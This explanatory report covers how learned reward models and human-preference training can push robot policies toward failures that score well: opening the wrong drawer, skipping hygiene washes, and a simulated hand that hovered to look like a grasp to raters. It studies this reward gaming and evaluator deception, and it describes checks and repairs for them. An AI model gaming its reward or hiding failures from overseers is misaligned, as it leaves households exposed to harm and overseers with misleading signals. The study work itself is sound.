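Each training run consisted of 40 rounds of 126 attempts. In five runs, the reward was Robometer's estimate, at the last frame, of the probability that the task was complete. In five control runs, the reward was the actual distance the middle drawer had opened, up to 54 mm. Luo and colleagues also did three runs with RoboReward and three with the training recipe that Robometer's developers had published. They tested every final policy on the same 512 starting conditions. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals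 that allow for variation between runs and between test attempts.

| Reward during training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |

Success and wrong-object failures both rose in all five runs trained with the Robometer reward. These runs produced 9.2 ± 3.8 points more wrong-object failures than runs rewarded for true completion (p = 0.008). Three more runs with each reward, on a different machine, gave a similar result, and the gap across all eight runs per reward was 8.3 ± 3.3 points. The starting policy, training method and number of attempts were the same for both rewards, so the choice of reward caused the difference.

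Robometer's published recipe rewards progress, subtracts a penalty for each time step and ends the attempt when the estimated chance of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of 4,464 drawer attempts, the estimate passed that threshold in 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of real successes. It also did so earlier when the robot opened the wrong drawer, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Because every step is penalised, opening the wrong drawer could earn more reward than opening the right one.

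A starting policy that opens the wrong drawer one time in seven is incompetent, but the increase in such failures during training looks like gaming because it grows with optimisation. In another set of five Robometer runs, from a different starting policy, Luo and colleagues tested the policies after every ten rounds. Wrong-object failures had risen from their starting level by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4. With true completion as the reward, wrong-object failures ended 1.6 points lower, a change small enough to be chance. This set is weaker evidence than the main one because its starting policy had already trained on learned rewards and the final 3.8-point increase has an interval of ±3.0.

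The success rate also understates the problem because it counts attempts that open both drawers as successes. Over the eight main Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but about half of that increase came from attempts that also opened the upper drawer. Successes that left the upper drawer closed rose by only 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 under true completion.

Whether the trained robot is an improvement depends on how much harm it does by choosing the wrong drawer. Suppose a wrong-object failure harms a household as much as a success helps it, and other failures do no harm. The starting policy is then worth 17.2 − 14.1 = 3.1 points per hundred attempts, and the policy after training on Robometer is worth about 27.4 − 25.0 = 2.4. Under these assumptions, training leaves the household slightly worse off, even though the robot's success rate rises by more than half.

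### The same policies on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran seven of the policies on a Franka Research 3, a common laboratory arm, with a real cabinet built to match the simulated one. They tested the starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer and three trained on true completion. Each trained policy had 40 trials and the starting policy had 120, with the conditions interleaved in random order. They did not train any of the policies further on the physical robot.

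Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on true completion. The gap between the two trained groups was 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. That interval is wide, but each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often (9, 11 and 9 times in 40 trials) than any of the three completion policies (3, 5 and 4 times). An earlier comparison of single policies also found more of these failures after Robometer training, but with only 40 trials per policy it was too small to be conclusive.

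Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% after training on Robometer and to 20.0% after training on true completion. The difference between the two trained groups could easily be due to chance, so a developer who compared only success rates would have had no reason to prefer one reward over the other. But the arm trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 29 of 120 trials and the right one in 21.

All the training happened in simulation. The trials show that a failure learned in simulation can persist on a physical robot, but not how often training on a physical robot would produce it. The dish-rack experiment is better evidence on that question, because Liang and colleagues trained on a physical arm and RoboReward made its mistakes on real images.

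### Why the accuracy check passed

AUROC, a standard measure of how well a model separates successes from failures, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts, which would reassure most developers.

But only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. In most of the other 352, the arm made little visible progress, and they were easy to tell from successes, with an AUROC of 0.914. Between successes and wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall figure is an average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

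0.850 ≈ (72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76. The runs from the other starting policy came close to this. Over nearly 21,000 attempts, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but it was 0.372 between successes and wrong-object failures, so attempts that opened the wrong drawer usually scored higher than successes. Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 opened the wrong drawer.

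Luo and colleagues found the cause by rescoring recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average scores fell to about 0.01, so Robometer distinguishes opening a drawer from lifting a cup. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, compared with 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. Its scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. RoboReward had the same fault.

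This is surprising, because both models had trained on mismatched videos and instructions. It also seems to conflict with Robometer's perfect record in the dish-rack task. One likely explanation is that a bowl looks different from the objects around it, while the drawers differ mainly in position. Earlier research has found that vision-language models are weak at spatial relations. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on recordings of a robot doing the same action to a different object in the same scene.

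Requiring a higher score before counting an attempt as a success would not help much with the drawers, because it would reject about as many successes as wrong-object failures. A higher threshold works when failures tend to get lower scores than successes. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. Accepting only answers with a probability above 0.8 greatly reduced the false positives in 40 hand-labelled recordings.

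### Which outcomes training makes more common

The accuracy figures explain why nobody would notice the problem beforehand. They don't explain why wrong-object failures increased, since Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes. For that, Luo and colleagues use a standard result about training that rewards a policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Such training looks for the policy π that maximises

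E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E[r] is the average reward, π₀ is the starting policy, and KL measures how much the new policy differs from π₀. A large β keeps the new policy close to π₀, so optimisation is weak.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one possible execution to another can't improve the total. This means that r − β log(π/π₀) must be the same for every execution. Rearranging gives

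π(execution) = π₀(execution) × e^(r/β) / M

where M is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting policy's executions, and makes the probabilities add up to one. In other words, training reweights what the policy already does, and executions with higher rewards gain weight at the expense of the rest.

To find the new share of an outcome, such as opening the wrong drawer, we add up all the executions that end that way. When β is large, e^(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the sum becomes

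new share ≈ old share × [1 + (mean reward of the outcome − mean reward of all executions) / β]

Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if it scores lower than success.

Robometer's mean score for the starting policy's attempts was 0.32 overall, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-object failures, so the other, ordinary failures must have averaged about 0.18. With β set to 2, successes would rise from 17% to about 20% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14% to about 16%, while ordinary failures would fall from 69% to about 64%. Training replaces low-scoring failures with a mixture of successes and high-scoring failures. Luo and colleagues saw this when they compared the same test conditions before and after training. In the five runs from the other starting policy, 302 ordinary failures turned into successes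 and 189 into wrong-object failures.

With strong optimisation, however, the few highest-scoring executions come to dominate, and if those are mostly wrong-object failures, success falls. Luo and colleagues showed this in a simpler version of the experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns to feed into an unchanged policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. That drop would be easy to detect with the success check. The failure is hardest to see earlier, when training has improved the robot but optimisation is not yet strong.

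The rule predicted the results of the simpler experiment well. Across 26 combinations of run and test condition, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. The rule is less accurate for full training, which can create movements that the starting policy never made. For the eight main Robometer runs, reweighting the starting policy's attempts predicted an increase of 7.2 points in wrong-object failures, but the measured increase was 10.2 points.

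Suppose a much better robot opens the right drawer 90% of the time, the wrong one 5% and neither 5%, with the same mean scores as before. The overall mean is then about 0.62, almost the same as the 0.61 for the wrong drawer. The rule suggests that more training would quickly reduce the ordinary failures and leave the wrong-object failures nearly unchanged, so the wrong-object failures would make up a growing share of the robot's remaining mistakes.

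### Predictions made before training

Luo and colleagues worked out this explanation after seeing the main drawer results, so they tested it on a new task. The robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and ignore a decoy cube, which was either blue or a nearly identical red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position. When the two cubes switched places, it usually stacked the other one.

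In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, and most of those scored badly. In the stacking task, it mainly replaces a correct stack, so it should become more common only if it scores higher. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the outcome for each of three arrangements.

Robometer happened to give higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. With the near-red decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the rule predicted that wrong stacks would increase. Training on Robometer's scores raised them from 20% to 69% of attempts over three runs. Training on true success eliminated them, so the rate of wrong stacks differed by 68.8 percentage points between the two rewards (interval 61.0 to 76.9).

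With the cubes swapped, Robometer's scores averaged 0.52 for wrong stacks and 0.73 for correct ones. The rule predicted that wrong stacks would not increase, and they fell from 18% to zero. The last arrangement returned the target to its original position but used both decoys in training. Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube very low, and because the policy made one choice of position for both decoys, the combined scores favoured the target's position. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero. Success reached 88% with the cubes swapped and 84% with both decoys.

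These results are strong because one reward model produced opposite outcomes when only the cubes' positions and the decoys changed. They also show that applying the rule takes some judgement, since a developer can choose the right comparison only by knowing what the policy would otherwise have done. In the swapped arrangement, wrong stacks scored 0.52 against a mean of 0.34 for all attempts. Someone using the drawer comparison would have predicted an increase that did not happen.

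### A check before training

Since the rule needs only the starting policy's behaviour, a developer can apply it before paying for any training. Luo and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

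The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If there is no simulator, a person can label the attempts from video. The check also flagged the reward on recordings of the physical arm, where the starting policy's wrong-object failures received an average reward of 0.59, compared with 0.10 across all its attempts.

The check was correct in all nine of their studies, five where it predicted an increase and four where it did not. They made seven of the predictions before training. This is a good record, but all nine studies come from one team and cover only two tasks and variants of two reward models.

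Someone also has to think of the failure first. Without their own label, wrong-drawer attempts would have been grouped with the other failures, whose low mean score would have hidden them. And if the starting policy never makes a particular mistake, there are no scores to average, although the policy might still learn that mistake during training.

### Putting the other objects back

When the check flags a reward, training more gently only slows the increase in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer", but the resulting score ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Using a small classifier as the reward, trained to recognise success from several hundred labelled attempts, raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. However, somebody has to provide labels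 for each task.

Their main repair needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the computer returns every object not named in the instruction to its original position, re-renders the camera frames and gives them to the same reward model. If the arm opened the upper drawer, the new frames show that drawer as it was at the start, and the attempt looks like a failure. The mean score of the starting policy's wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

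Three drawer runs with this reward raised success by 14.1 ± 4.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7, almost the same as when true completion was the reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, the repaired policies succeeded about as often as the Robometer policies but opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2%.

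Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, which confirms that the reset made the difference. A simpler rule gave no reward if any other object moved more than 1 mm. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer that far, and after training on this rule only 25 of 512 attempts succeeded. A household robot would face the same difficulty, since it can hardly load a dishwasher without touching the plates already there.

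The repair relies on a simulator that can restore the scene exactly, so a robot that learns in someone's kitchen couldn't use it. It also removes the reward for disturbing other objects but doesn't add a penalty. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the simulator stands the glass up again before scoring. Anyone who uses this method in a simulated home would need to score side effects separately.

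### From a drawer to a household

The experiments cover two short tasks in simulation and only the drawer task on a physical robot. A drawer attempt is one action lasting 300 simulator steps, whereas cleaning a kitchen takes dozens of actions over many minutes. Lee and colleagues leave longer tasks with several stages to future work. None of this evidence comes from a home, and the policies were far less reliable than the laundry-folding robots now on trial, so the size of the increase may not carry over to household robots.

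The failure was also immediate and visible. A person watching the video could see which drawer had opened, and a better reward model could in principle detect it too. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer has no direct information about contact forces or grip stability, may miss rare or subtle failures, and was not trained to predict dangerous states.

The rule doesn't depend on whether a failure is visible. If wiping a worktop with a dirty cloth looks the same on camera as cleaning it properly, the two should get similar scores. In a robot that still fails often, training should then make both proper cleaning and dirty wiping more common. This is an extrapolation, because neither Luo and colleagues nor Liang and colleagues tested any harm that develops slowly. The four-step check would also be harder to carry out, because a few seconds of video are enough to label a wrong drawer,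 while labelling a contaminated worktop requires a swab or a reliable record of where the cloth has been.

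## How can a finished chore leave a home less hygienic?

A robot can spread contamination from one object to the next one it touches. *HygieneRoboBench* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) describes a robot with two grippers that moves a contaminated tray and then picks up a spoon before arranging some fruit. The left gripper transfers contamination from the tray to the spoon's handle. The spoon stays contaminated even if the robot then washes both grippers, so when the right gripper takes hold of the spoon, the robot has to wash that gripper again before touching the fruit with it.

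Whether the fruit is safe depends on the *contact history*, the record of what each gripper, tool and surface has touched and whether it has been cleaned since. The fruit bowl looks the same at the end whether or not the robot did the second wash. The order of events also matters, because the gripper is clean only if the robot washed it after moving the tray.

Many shared surfaces in a home pass contamination on. The review *Food Safety in Home Kitchens* lists sink drains, dishcloths, sponges and the handles of fridges, kettles and taps among the most contaminated places in a kitchen. A robot that fetches food, runs the tap and wipes up will touch several of them in one chore. A dirty cloth can also make later cleaning less effective. *Material matters*, a review of microbes on indoor surfaces, reports that cleaning with detergent works less well with a cloth that picked up *Salmonella* from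 raw poultry and was then left overnight, possibly because the cloth puts the bacteria back on the surfaces.

### Contamination in kitchens that people clean

Most of the measurements come from studies of people, who make the same mistakes. *Microbiological and observational analysis of cross contamination risks during domestic food preparation* describes tests in a model home kitchen. In 29% of sessions, the researchers found *Campylobacter*, a common cause of food poisoning, on prepared salads, cleaning materials or surfaces that touched food.

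Cleaning up after preparing food helps less than people expect. Cogan, Slader and colleagues (2002) studied how well common household cleaning procedures work in *Achieving hygiene in the domestic kitchen*. The review *Too clean, or not too clean* describes an experiment by Cogan's group in which people prepared contaminated chickens in home kitchens, washed up in a bowl of hot water and detergent, and wiped the surfaces with the dishcloth. Afterwards, 15.3% of hands and surfaces were still contaminated. The review notes that people judge cleanliness by eye. Detergent can remove the microbes, but only with proper washing and a thorough rinse under running water.

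Counting visible hygiene steps doesn't solve the problem either. If a robot maker awarded a point for each wash, the robot could end up washing often but badly. The news site Technology Networks reported on a study in which a quarter of participants contaminated their salad with raw chicken. Of those advised not to wash the chicken, since washing can splash bacteria around the sink, 93% left it unwashed, compared with 39% of the others. But the salads had similar levels of contamination whether or not people washed the chicken. The researchers suspected poor handwashing and poorly sanitised sinks. *Food Safety in Home Kitchens* describes another experiment, in which *Campylobacter* remained on between 73% and 100% of the hands that people said they had washed after touching raw chicken.

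Allergens are easier to trace than bacteria because they don't multiply. In 2020, Bedford and colleagues tested wiping methods for the US Food and Drug Administration by putting peanut, milk and egg products on stainless steel, textured plastic and maple wood, then wiping or washing the surfaces. The UK Food Standards Agency's *Review of the literature and guidance on food allergen cleaning* reports that dry paper and dry cloths left allergens on surfaces that sometimes looked clean, and carried them to other surfaces. One sanitising wipe left some residue of every food on every surface. Peanut butter on plastic took four wipes to remove.

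Bedford and colleagues also contaminated a cloth soaked in sanitiser and wiped four clean surfaces with it in turn, dipping it in sanitiser for 15 seconds between surfaces. The dry foods reached some of the second surfaces but none of the third. Peanut butter reached the third, and left a faint trace on the fourth when the surfaces were steel. The dips therefore worked well, though not perfectly. FDA's *Allergen Removal and Transfer Using Wiping and Cleaning Methods* concluded that a full wash, rinse, sanitise and air-dry was effective. A robot can therefore clean a worktop properly, but the worktop may look no better than it would after a dry wipe.

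Vacuuming can mislead in the same way. The Food Standards Agency describes a 2010 experiment by Jackson and Al-Taher, who vacuumed dry peanut flour, milk powder, egg powder and soy products off samples of kitchen materials. Most surfaces looked clean afterwards, but protein tests were positive for every food on every surface.

Dishwashers can also spread allergens. The Allergen Bureau's *Can clean kitchen surfaces still carry allergen risk?* summarises experiments by Kidd and colleagues, published in 2026, in which commercial dishwashing machines generally removed more allergen than hand washing. However, sticky foods such as tahini and almond butter often left detectable residue on items that looked clean, and the shared wash water could carry allergens onto clean items. Removing food before the wash helped, so a robot that skipped scraping the plates to save time could leave more allergen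 on the whole load.

### What makers and researchers measure in cleaning robots

Tests of cleaning robots usually measure how much floor they cover, how much debris they pick up, and how quickly they work. *CleanUpBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests a simulated wheeled robot with a sweeper and an arm in 20 indoor scenes. It measures the share of the floor the robot covers, the share of debris it sweeps up and objects it grasps, the distance it travels per item, its collisions, how smoothly it moves, and how long it takes.

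Each piece of debris counts only once, so a robot vacuum would gain nothing from the textbook trick of ejecting its dust and collecting it again. But none of the measures depends on what is on the robot's brush or gripper. If the robot drives through a raw egg and then sweeps the rest of the kitchen, it still gets full marks for coverage. Going back over the smeared floor would worsen its score on *sweep redundancy*, the share of the swept area that the robot passed over more than once. Li and colleagues warn that finishing faster can mean cleaning less thoroughly.

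The International Electrotechnical Commission's (IEC) *Surface cleaning appliances* (2020, amended 2022) is the current test standard for robot vacuums. It sets out how to measure dust, debris and fibre removal, the gaps and thresholds a robot can get past, room coverage, energy use, noise and speed. These measurements are useful for comparing products, and the standard explicitly excludes safety requirements. The IEC's draft standard for mopping robots, *Surface cleaning appliances* (2026), also covers cleaning performance, navigation and mobility. A mopping robot matters more for hygiene than a vacuum does because it takes a wet pad from room to room.

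Microbiological tests of robot vacuums and mops are hard to find. The closest work is on robot animals that people stroke. In *Microbial contamination and efficacy of disinfection procedures of companion robots*, Bradwell, Johnson and colleagues (2020) measured the microbes on eight of these robots after four care home residents had handled them, and again after cleaning. Care staff had worried about infection, and the researchers noted that little had been published on the question. There is still little basis for estimating how much contamination a robot mop carries from a bathroom into a kitchen.

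### Kitchen plans with hidden failures

Language models often plan a home robot's chores, so researchers can check the written plan for contamination before a robot carries it out. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave six language models 100 cooking tasks, from yogurt toast to red velvet cupcakes. The models had to write out every action, such as walking to the fridge, opening it and grabbing the chicken.

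A program then ran each plan in a symbolic kitchen, a list of objects and their states with no images or physics. The kitchen has 77 actions and 262 objects, which allow about 46,800 realistic interactions. Lu and colleagues used a language model to extract them from online recipes and corrected the results by hand.

Every action has preconditions and effects. For example, the robot can grab an egg only if its hand is empty. When a plan breaks a precondition, the program records an *immediate failure*, which a real robot would usually notice because the action wouldn't work. The program also tracks changes that don't block any action. When raw meat or an unwashed vegetable touches a surface, the program marks the surface as contaminated, and the next food to touch that surface becomes contaminated too.

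After the last step, the program checks the final state for *latent failures*, errors that spoil a plan's result without stopping it from running. Serving contaminated food counts as one if the robot did not cook the food after it was contaminated. In the main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds, but nothing the robot does later can make the salad safe.

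Between 29% and 56% of plans contained a latent failure, depending on the model. The most common cause was that the model lost track of how contamination spreads through contact, but latent failures also include ovens left on and forgotten baking powder. No model wrote more than 17 completely correct plans out of 100. The tests took place in March 2026, so newer models may do better.

GPT-5.4's 56% is higher than the share of failures that a success check would miss, because many of those plans also contained an immediate failure. Of GPT-5.4's 100 plans, 26 would have run without a visible problem, and half of those had a latent failure. The table gives the same calculation for the three proprietary models, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that Lu and colleagues call *counterfactual foresight simulation*.

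| Model and prompt | Plans with a latent failure | Plans with no immediate failure | Of these, plans with a latent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 56 | 26 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4, foresight | 17 | 62 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 32 | 34 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, foresight | 24 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 29 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, foresight | 20 | 65 | 13 |

The foresight prompt tells the model to predict what each action will change, check for hazards, and revise the action if necessary before writing it down. Latent failures per plan fell by 69% for GPT-5.4 and 72% for Claude Opus 4.6, but by only 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one recipe, GPT-5.4 originally handled raw bacon and then touched the bread with unwashed hands. With the foresight prompt, it handled the bread first, which avoided the contamination without extra washing.

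Some of the improvement may have come from more computation, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also used more reasoning effort in the foresight runs. The prompt also names particular hazards, including shared cutting boards and unwashed hands, so it may be less effective against hazards it doesn't list. Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer latent failures overall, but many more of its plans ran without a visible error. As a result, the number of flawed plans that would pass a success check rose from 4 to 13, as the last rows of the table show.

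Lu and colleagues also tested each part of the prompt separately on GPT-5.4. Asking it only to keep track of objects and positions reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan, but latent failures stayed about the same, at 1.13 compared with 1.11. Asking it only to check for safety hazards halved latent failures but did little to reduce immediate ones. A planner can therefore become much more reliable at finishing tasks without becoming more hygienic.

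Feedback during the task made the difference larger. With a method called ReAct, GPT-5.4 received an update after every action and could change its plan. Immediate failures fell to 0.06 per plan, while latent failures rose to 1.98. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback contains no signal about latent failures, and that the extra actions from replanning create more chances to contaminate something.

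SIMMER's final check covers ingredients and appliances, so a contaminated cutting board counts against a plan only if it spoils food within that plan. The plan still passes if the robot leaves the dirty board on the worktop and it is used for a salad the next day.

### Starting from a contact history

*HygieneRoboBench* covers that case, because each of its 624 tasks begins partway through the robot's work. The tasks belong to 134 families, including food preparation, laundry, tidying bedrooms and pet care. The planner receives a request, a log of earlier actions and contacts, the room's current state, the remaining time and supplies, and the user's priorities, such as saving water before saving replacement gripper pads. It then writes the rest of the plan or reports that no safe plan exists, which is the right answer in 20 of the tasks. A separate program replays the log and then the new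 plan, and checks whether the plan meets the goal and the hygiene rules with the time and supplies available.

In one task, the robot has to put away leftovers. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote a plan that put every item in the requested place. But one of the robot's grippers had picked up peanut residue from a shared handle, and the plan used that gripper to lift a food container that the task rules protected from contamination. The replay tracked the residue to the container, and Chen and colleagues counted the plan as a failure, although it would have passed a check of where the items ended up.

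This kind of mistake could be serious for a household with a peanut allergy, even months after the original spill. In *Persistence of peanut allergen on a table surface*, researchers smeared peanut butter on a table and could still detect the allergen 110 days later. A single cleaning wipe then removed it. A robot that keeps its contact log for only a day could miss the residue.

To test whether planners use the log, Chen and colleagues made pairs of tasks with the same request, room, supplies and user priorities, differing only in certain contact records. In 180 pairs, this difference changes which safe plan uses the fewest resources. In another 92, it doesn't affect the best plan.

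A planner could be safe in both halves of a pair without reading the log, by cleaning everything every time. Chen and colleagues therefore also counted the pairs in which both plans were the safe option that best fit the user's priorities. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was safe in both halves of 162 relevant pairs, but only 118 met this stricter standard. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 157 and 141. Excess cleaning explains only part of the difference. Some of DeepSeek's safe plans wasted time instead, as in a hot-cocoa task where it waited until the cocoa was ready before putting out the marshmallows.

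Chen and colleagues checked the pairs by swapping their contact histories while keeping the finished plans the same. In the relevant pairs, 1,699 plans were both safe and most efficient before the swap, and none was both afterward. In the irrelevant pairs, none of the 1,288 swaps changed the result. This is good evidence that the relevant pairs depend on contact history, within the benchmark's rules.

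| Planner | Tasks resolved safely | Invalid plans | Safe tasks wrongly rejected | No plan or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 78.5% | 108 | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.7% | 44 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.7% | 48 | 7 | 3 |
| Rule-SAT | 30.9% | 4 | 12 | 415 |
| Hygiene-NSP | 94.4% | 0 | 13 | 22 |

The invalid plans include some that missed the goal, ran over the time limit or used too many supplies, so GPT-5.6-Sol's 108 invalid plans are an upper limit on its hygiene failures. GPT-5.6-Sol resolved 87.5% of the easy tasks and 68.8% of the hard ones, and the other planners also did worse as the tasks became harder.

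### How the hybrid planner works

Hygiene-NSP, which Chen and colleagues built alongside the benchmark, uses a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to understand the request but not to write the plan. The model lists the goals, the objects involved and any time requirements. An ordinary program checks that those objects exist and turns the goals and the public hygiene rules into constraints. The system then replays the contact log from the beginning to work out what is contaminated now. If the robot washed a gripper and later touched a dirty tray with it, the replay marks the gripper as dirty.

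A constraint solver, a program that searches for combinations of choices that satisfy fixed rules, then chooses the actions and their start times. It rejects any plan that would contaminate a protected object. Among the remaining plans, it looks for the one that does best on the user's first priority, then uses the second priority to break ties, and so on. In the example of the spoon and the fruit, the solver has the robot wash the gripper if the user wants to save replacement pads, and replace the pad if the user wants to save water.

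The solver plans the cleaning and the chore together because each affects the other. Washing a gripper is useless if the next action contaminates it again, and it may use water needed for the dishes. When the solver finds no plan, it either proves that none exists or reports that it couldn't determine whether one exists.

The language model was good at interpreting what the user wanted, and the solver was much better at tracking contamination. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 108 invalid plans when it worked alone, but none when it only interpreted the requests and the solver did the planning. Rule-SAT, which uses the same solver but interprets requests with fixed rules, failed to reach an answer in 415 tasks.

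The absence of invalid plans is less impressive because the solver and the evaluating program use the same hygiene rules. If one of those rules is wrong about how peanut residue spreads, both programs will make the same mistake. Hygiene-NSP also resolved fewer cleaning and laundry tasks than Gemini 3.6 Flash, 86.9% compared with 92.3%.

When Hygiene-NSP failed, it left the chore undone, which a household can see. But a score based on completed placements would give those failures zero and DeepSeek's peanut plan full marks.

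### From written plans to real kitchens

Both benchmarks make hygiene easier to plan for than it would be in a home. They list which contacts spread contamination and which treatments remove it, and a step such as washing a gripper always works as described. In a real home, washing can miss a spot, a gripper might brush against a handle without the robot noticing, and people will touch the same handles without adding anything to the robot's log.

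The rules may also exaggerate some risks. SIMMER treats a surface as either contaminated or not, whereas in the cloth experiment by Bedford and colleagues, most foods had disappeared by the third surface. Chen and colleagues plan to test physical robots and measure contamination. Until then, the failure rates show how well language models follow hygiene rules, but are little help in estimating how often a robot would make someone ill.

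### What training on finished chores could do

The mistakes in both benchmarks are incompetence, not gaming. The planners lost track of contamination, and nobody had trained them on a score that such mistakes would raise. Neither team trained a planner on task completion and then measured contamination, so the effect of such training can only be inferred.

Suppose a maker asks a model for many plans, keeps only those that run without an immediate failure, and trains the model to write more like them. If the new plans resemble the ones the maker kept, almost all of them will run. Based on SIMMER's results, the share containing a latent failure would fall slightly for GPT-5.4, from 56% to 50%, rise from 32% to 50% for Gemini 3 Flash, and barely change for Claude Opus 4.6, from 29% to about 27%. These estimates are rough because they rest on one plan per recipe, and simple recipes are more likely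 to survive the selection. But they suggest that rewarding completion alone can remove almost every error that anyone would notice while leaving a high rate of contamination.

A score that also rewards speed or savings should have a more predictable effect. *HygieneRoboBench* compares safe plans on ten costs, including water, disinfectant, replacement parts, energy and time. Skipping a wash never increases any of them. This does no harm in the benchmark, because an unsafe plan fails whatever it costs. But if a maker scored only the finished placements and the costs, the peanut plan would score better without the change of gripper pad. Through training, the robot would gradually learn to game this score by skipping washes and pad changes, just as it would learn to favour the shared cloth.

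Mistakes that take no extra time to avoid, such as handling the bacon before the bread, should stay about as common as they were, because a score based on speed doesn't favour either order. A maker could check this by replaying the contact history of plans from lightly and heavily optimised versions of a planner, and counting skipped washes separately from steps done in the wrong order.

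## Can a robot earn good ratings by hiding its failures?

If a robot skips washing a worktop while its owner isn't watching, and the worktop looks clean, the owner won't know to lower the robot's rating. A policy trained on people's approval gets better at whatever those people can see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the best-known example, a simulated robot hand trained to grasp an object. People watched short videos of its attempts and chose the better ones. The hand learned to hover in front of the object without touching it, which looked like a successful grasp on camera.

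The raters could not judge depth well from a flat image, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help them. This solved the problem for that task, but someone had to notice the trick first.

### How people's choices become a reward

The method behind the hand was meant for tasks whose rewards are hard to write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

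1. The policy acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to increase a predicted reward.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A neural network learns to predict the reward from the person's choices.

The network assumes that people usually prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If the predicted totals are R₁ and R₂, then

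P(person prefers clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, for example, the predicted probability that the person chooses the first clip is about 73%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The method needs little human effort. For the simulated robotics tasks, contractors made about 700 comparisons, each taking three to five seconds. Developers now use versions of this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train most chatbots.

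Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of comparisons. But raters who can't see depth make the same error every time the hand is in front of the object, so the network learns to reward this position. They also kept collecting comparisons during training, which stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. This helps when the learned reward doesn't match what people prefer, but if the raters themselves are mistaken, more comparisons from the same camera reinforce the mistake.

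A two-second clip of a robot wiping a worktop would show whether its arm moves smoothly and whether the crumbs disappear, but not what the cloth touched a minute earlier.

### When people see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF rewards when people see only part of each attempt. They assume that a person forms a belief about the unseen part and compares attempts by their expected value. Each attempt has a true value, G, and an apparent value, G_obs, which is the value the person expects given what they saw. Standard RLHF treats the person as if they had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise the apparent value.

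The person can be wrong in either direction:

- The *overestimation error*, E⁺, is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, or zero if it doesn't.
- The *underestimation error*, E⁻, is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent one, or zero if it doesn't.

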